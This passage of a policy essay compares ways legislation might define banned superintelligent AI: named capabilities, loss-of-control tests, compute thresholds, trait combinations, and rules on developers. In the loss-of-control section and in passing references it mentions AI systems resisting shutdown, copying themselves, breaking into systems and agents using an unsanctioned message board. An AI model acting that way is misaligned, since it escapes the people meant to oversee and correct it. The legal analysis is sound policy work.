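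However, the public model may fail as well. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories have already built. Schlangen accepts that the word "greatly" leaves room for argument, though it does not qualify "automate". People could disagree, for instance, about whether the near-doubling that METR found in the pace of Anthropic's progress is large enough to count.

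A defender of the bill can answer that automating "the process" of research could mean automating all of it, which no public model does. Courts also give little weight to a press release when the statute is clear. A judge could also read the phrase "could lead to" as limiting the list to abilities that bring superintelligence closer.

The judge would have to interpret deception much more narrowly than the bill's wording does, because almost any chatbot, including models small enough to run on a laptop, can write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one. Read literally, the bill bans nearly all general-purpose AI, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that it would not pause every AI system. The assurance does hold for the image reader, which can mislead a doctor only by making a mistake.

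The verbs are also a problem, because a hospital that downloads an open-weight model to summarise its notes possesses that model, and so does an outside evaluator who takes a copy to check it for dangerous abilities. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties, which carry a maximum sentence of 20 years, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and carrying on without a good enough reason, and many people who train frontier models know that new abilities may appear during training.

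In their September summary, Sanders and Casar said the new agency would supervise the "removal" of dangerous abilities from a model and order destruction only for superintelligence itself. This milder approach is more proportionate, but removal is hard to verify. Astra's refusals, for example, block its strongest cyber abilities for most customers without removing them.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Schlangen points out that the present bill uses this term once and never defines it, so the new bill would need a definition. The new bill could prohibit an activity instead of an ability. A company could own a model capable of AI research but could not let it design and train its successor without human approval at each stage. Chemical weapons law similarly lets a factory own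 chemicals with lawful uses but forbids turning them into nerve gas.

A rule on the activity would leave the public model legal and forbid the most worrying use of the research model. It would also need inspectors inside the laboratories, because outsiders cannot see whether a person or an AI decides on the next experiment. Human approval could become a formality, as it can when a tired radiologist accepts the software's reading. A thief who copied the research model would have all of its abilities and would not follow the rule.

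### Loss of control as the test

Some definitions name the feared outcome directly. The other half of the September summary's definition of superintelligence covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". According to Fortune, the bill as introduced also covers the destruction of humanity.

A British bill relies much more heavily on this kind of test. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up. It would stop the development of systems that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because they are able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would also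 monitor and restrict precursors, create offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain, and this one probably won't either.

The British definition avoids the argument about which humans a system has to outperform. It doesn't depend on whether a model is better than a lawyer at contracts or whether anyone calls it AGI. The software that reads mammograms is clearly outside the definition, because no amount of skill at that task would let it displace a government.

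Applying the definition in advance is harder. Testers can't conclusively prove that a system could subvert a government unless it actually does, so they would have to test for related capabilities instead. They might check whether a model resists shutdown, copies itself to other machines or breaks into a simulated ministry. An outcome test therefore still needs a list of capabilities, and somebody other than Parliament may end up writing it.

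Whether a model is banned also depends on how well its target is defended. If in March a model can disable the computers that dispatch police and ambulances, and engineers fix the weakness in June, the model goes from illegal to legal without changing. A narrow hacking program could also "render ineffective" a public authority by locking its files, although nobody would call the program superintelligent. Parliament may well want to ban that program, but it would be doing so in a law about superintelligence.

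Whether the public model would be banned depends on a few words. A prosecutor would struggle to show that Astra could overthrow a government. Showing that it is capable of "undermining" one would be easier, since a model that writes a million convincing false notices about polling stations arguably has that ability. The British phrase "serious damage" is harder to satisfy, so the bill is somewhat less likely to cover public models than the September summary was.

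The research model might pass the test even if the test measures its abilities accurately. It may be unable to overthrow anything itself, and the danger lies in what it could build. The British bill addresses this through its provisions on precursors, but those have the same problems as any list of capabilities.

Schlangen's broader objection to the American bill is that it bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection can't be decisive by itself, because governments restrict explosives and machine guns for the same reason. But criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a developer may not know whether a model could disempower humanity, whereas a gun dealer can recognise a machine gun.

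In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for failing to give fair notice. The provision covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate its risk and then decide how much risk was too much. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a risk standard to a person's actual conduct.

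A ban on superintelligence falls between the two. The system would be real and testable, but the catastrophe would be hypothetical. The phrase "could lead to" is the most open to challenge, because almost any advance in computing could lead to superintelligence eventually. Congress could reduce the problem by having an agency test a system and order the company to stop if it finds the system is banned, so that only someone who defied the order would risk prison.

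### Training compute

A compute threshold gives much better notice, because a developer can work out the figure before starting. For large language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token a model processes in training, it performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁶ operations, or FLOP.

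Whether the law would treat this model as a danger depends on where a legislature sets the computing threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is among the strictest proposals. Its treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would require federal testing for models above 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10²⁷.

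| Law or proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | The model with 6 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Prohibition on training | 600 times the limit |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | 60 times the limit |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Pause until the new department has set rules | 60 times the limit |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties for frontier developers | 6 times the limit |
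| Hawley's bill | 10²⁶ | Compulsory federal testing | 6 times the limit |
| Aguirre's cap | 10²⁷ | Prohibition | Below the limit |

The two prohibitions in the table set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues defend their low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They acknowledge that existing models exceed their limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

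The image reader is far below all of these thresholds. With 100 million parameters and training data equivalent to 10 billion tokens, it would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins. A hospital tool built on a frontier model is different, because the compute used to train the underlying model would count too.

Developers of the leading public models don't publish all the figures that the formula requires, so the 2-trillion-parameter model is only an illustration. The result also depends on which parameters are counted, because many large models use only some of them for each token. If the model in the example used 200 billion at a time, its training would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold, even though its total number of parameters is the same. Techniques that improve a model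 after the main training run add operations that a developer might or might not count.

Aguirre would also limit how fast anyone can run a system, to 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a developer trying to secretly exceed the cap of 10²⁷ operations would need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which would give inspectors time to notice.

The running limit is less effective against large numbers of agents. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 2 trillion parameters needs 4 × 10¹² operations per token. At 10²⁰ operations per second, it could produce 25 million tokens a second, enough for 2.5 million agents writing ten tokens a second each. That is about 2,000 times the number of agents that used the unsanctioned message board in July.

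### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Lawmakers use training compute to estimate what a model can do, but the estimate becomes less reliable as better methods and data reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Suppose the computation needed halves every eight months. After two years, a developer could match the model in the example with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold. If a dangerous model would need 10²⁸ operations today, ten times Aguirre's cap, it would fit under the cap in a little over two years.

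Developers can also make models more capable without a larger training run, by letting a model work longer on each problem or by training a small model on a large one's answers. The research model is the most troubling case because part of its work would be finding more efficient training methods.

Legislatures can revise the limit. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, requires the energy secretary to propose rules that keep up with improvements in algorithms, and Congress Docket notes that Congress could approve a different definition of an advanced system. But a lower limit covers more developers. To cover the same level of ability after two years at the assumed rate of improvement, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 1.25 × 10²⁵. By then, smaller companies and perhaps some universities could afford to train a model of that size.

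Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which a hospital's research department could afford. These restrictions are consistent with the aim of limiting training, since a limit does little if better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. But a treaty aimed at a few frontier laboratories would then also supervise algorithm researchers and radiologists.

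A compute threshold works better as a trigger for closer review than as the definition of a crime. If the threshold is wrong, a harmless developer then has to do some testing and paperwork, rather than give up its model as it would under a prohibition.

### Aguirre's combination of traits

Aguirre's main proposal would classify AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without human direction), generality (how many kinds of task they can do) and intelligence (how well they do them). The law would permit systems that are high on one or two of these traits, which Aguirre calls "Tool AI", and ban those that are high on all three.

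*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay on AGI, *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of systems that are autonomous, general or highly capable, but only one of the three. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo is highly capable, but only at the board game Go, which it plays better than any human. Systems with two of these traits would stay legal but need "major efforts to manage". Aguirre thinks tools can do harm too, and compares a chainsaw, which can cut off a hand but doesn't act on its own, with a pet tiger.

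Requiring the combination of autonomy, generality and capability makes sense because people can keep control of a system that lacks any one of them. A narrow system can't adapt when someone changes the situation, and a passive one does nothing until someone asks it a question. If a system is autonomous and general but bad at everything, its owner can switch it off.

Aguirre also thinks society would lose little. Medical researchers could use powerful narrow tools and expert systems that only answer questions, and they would make the discoveries themselves. Keep The Future Human concedes that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

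The image reader is permitted because it has only one trait. If a hospital let it order further scans on its own authority, it would have two traits and need more supervision, but it would still be permitted.

The public model is much harder to classify. It is general, it performs at a professional level in many fields, and agents built on it carry out long tasks without help. Aguirre would allow general systems at human but not superhuman level, so the answer again depends on which humans they are compared with. His 2025 essay also describes tools as manageable while they stay comparable to "today's most cutting-edge systems". The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so that description does not clearly apply to them.

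Autonomy is the weak point of such a limit, because it often comes from the software around a model. A company could sell a general, highly intelligent system that only answers questions, and so has just two of the traits, and a customer could spend an afternoon writing software that turns it into an agent. The law would have to cover the customer as well or treat the model as if that software already existed. Aguirre partly accepts this, and wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, since users can remove the safety measures.

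For autonomous systems, Keep The Future Human asks for a guarantee that gives a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Aircraft engineers already work this way. The ideal would be a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can now prove such things for short programs and simple properties, but doing so for an agent that browses the open web would be far harder.

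The research model is autonomous and extremely capable, so it seems an obvious case for a ban. But its developer could argue that the model is narrow because AI research is one field. A regulator would reply that doing research unaided involves reading, programming, mathematics and planning, which most people would call general. The regulator should win, but a law that exists mainly to stop such a model should not leave room for the developer's argument.

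All three traits are also matters of degree. Suppose evaluators score each from 0 to 10 and the law bars any system that scores at least 7 on all three. A system with scores of 10, 10 and 6 would be legal, while one with 7, 7 and 7 would not. Developers would quickly learn to build systems that score just below 7 on one trait and high on the other two.

Hawley's bill also defines superintelligence by a combination of traits, including autonomous operation over long periods and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket. The U.S. Senate text directs the energy secretary to assess whether models could become superintelligent and to prepare options in case they do, including nationalisation, but it does not ban such systems. Nobody goes to prison if the secretary misjudges a borderline model, so this definition does not need to be as precise as the one in the Sanders and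 Casar bill.

### Regulating the developer instead

| Where the line is | Image reader | Public model | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ability | Permitted | Depends on which humans | Could escape if it is weak outside research |
| Named capabilities | Permitted | Banned on a literal reading of the Sanders and Casar list | Banned |
| Loss of control | Permitted | Probably permitted | Could escape, because the danger is its successor |
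| Training compute | Permitted | Depends on the number | Depends on the number, and on how efficient training has become |
| Combination of traits | Permitted | At or near the line | Probably banned |

Every approach permits the image reader, so the difficulty lies entirely in classifying frontier models. Naming capabilities is the only approach sure to ban the research model, and the existing list of capabilities would probably ban the public model too.

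One response is to define the companies before the systems. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" among its defined terms, as the American state laws already do in some form. A legislature could base the category on annual spending on AI research, which appears in a company's accounts. A spending threshold should last longer than a compute threshold, because the leading companies tend to spend the money they save through better algorithms on more ambitious models.

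The July break-in supports this approach. A rule based on compute or on use might have missed the leading prototype, but OpenAI was clearly a frontier developer. A duty to secure its test systems would have covered all of the agents together, whatever the prototype's size or abilities.

The category also has gaps. Google builds both frontier models and narrow software for reading medical images, so the duties would have to apply only to its frontier work and leave the medical software to the medical regulator. The category could miss a small team that uses an unusually efficient method to build something dangerous on a modest budget. It could also miss someone who steals a model or downloads one with open weights, because that person didn't develop it.

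A rule on developers establishes who must open their laboratories to evaluators, but to identify the system that has to be stopped, the evaluators would still need a capability to test for. Completing a whole cycle of AI research without human help is a better candidate than exceeding human intelligence, because a tester can set the task and check the result. The agency could then order the developer to stop work on that one system, with criminal penalties for defying the order. The test's reliability would depend heavily on how hard the evaluators tried, since a model given poor tools can look far less capable than it is.
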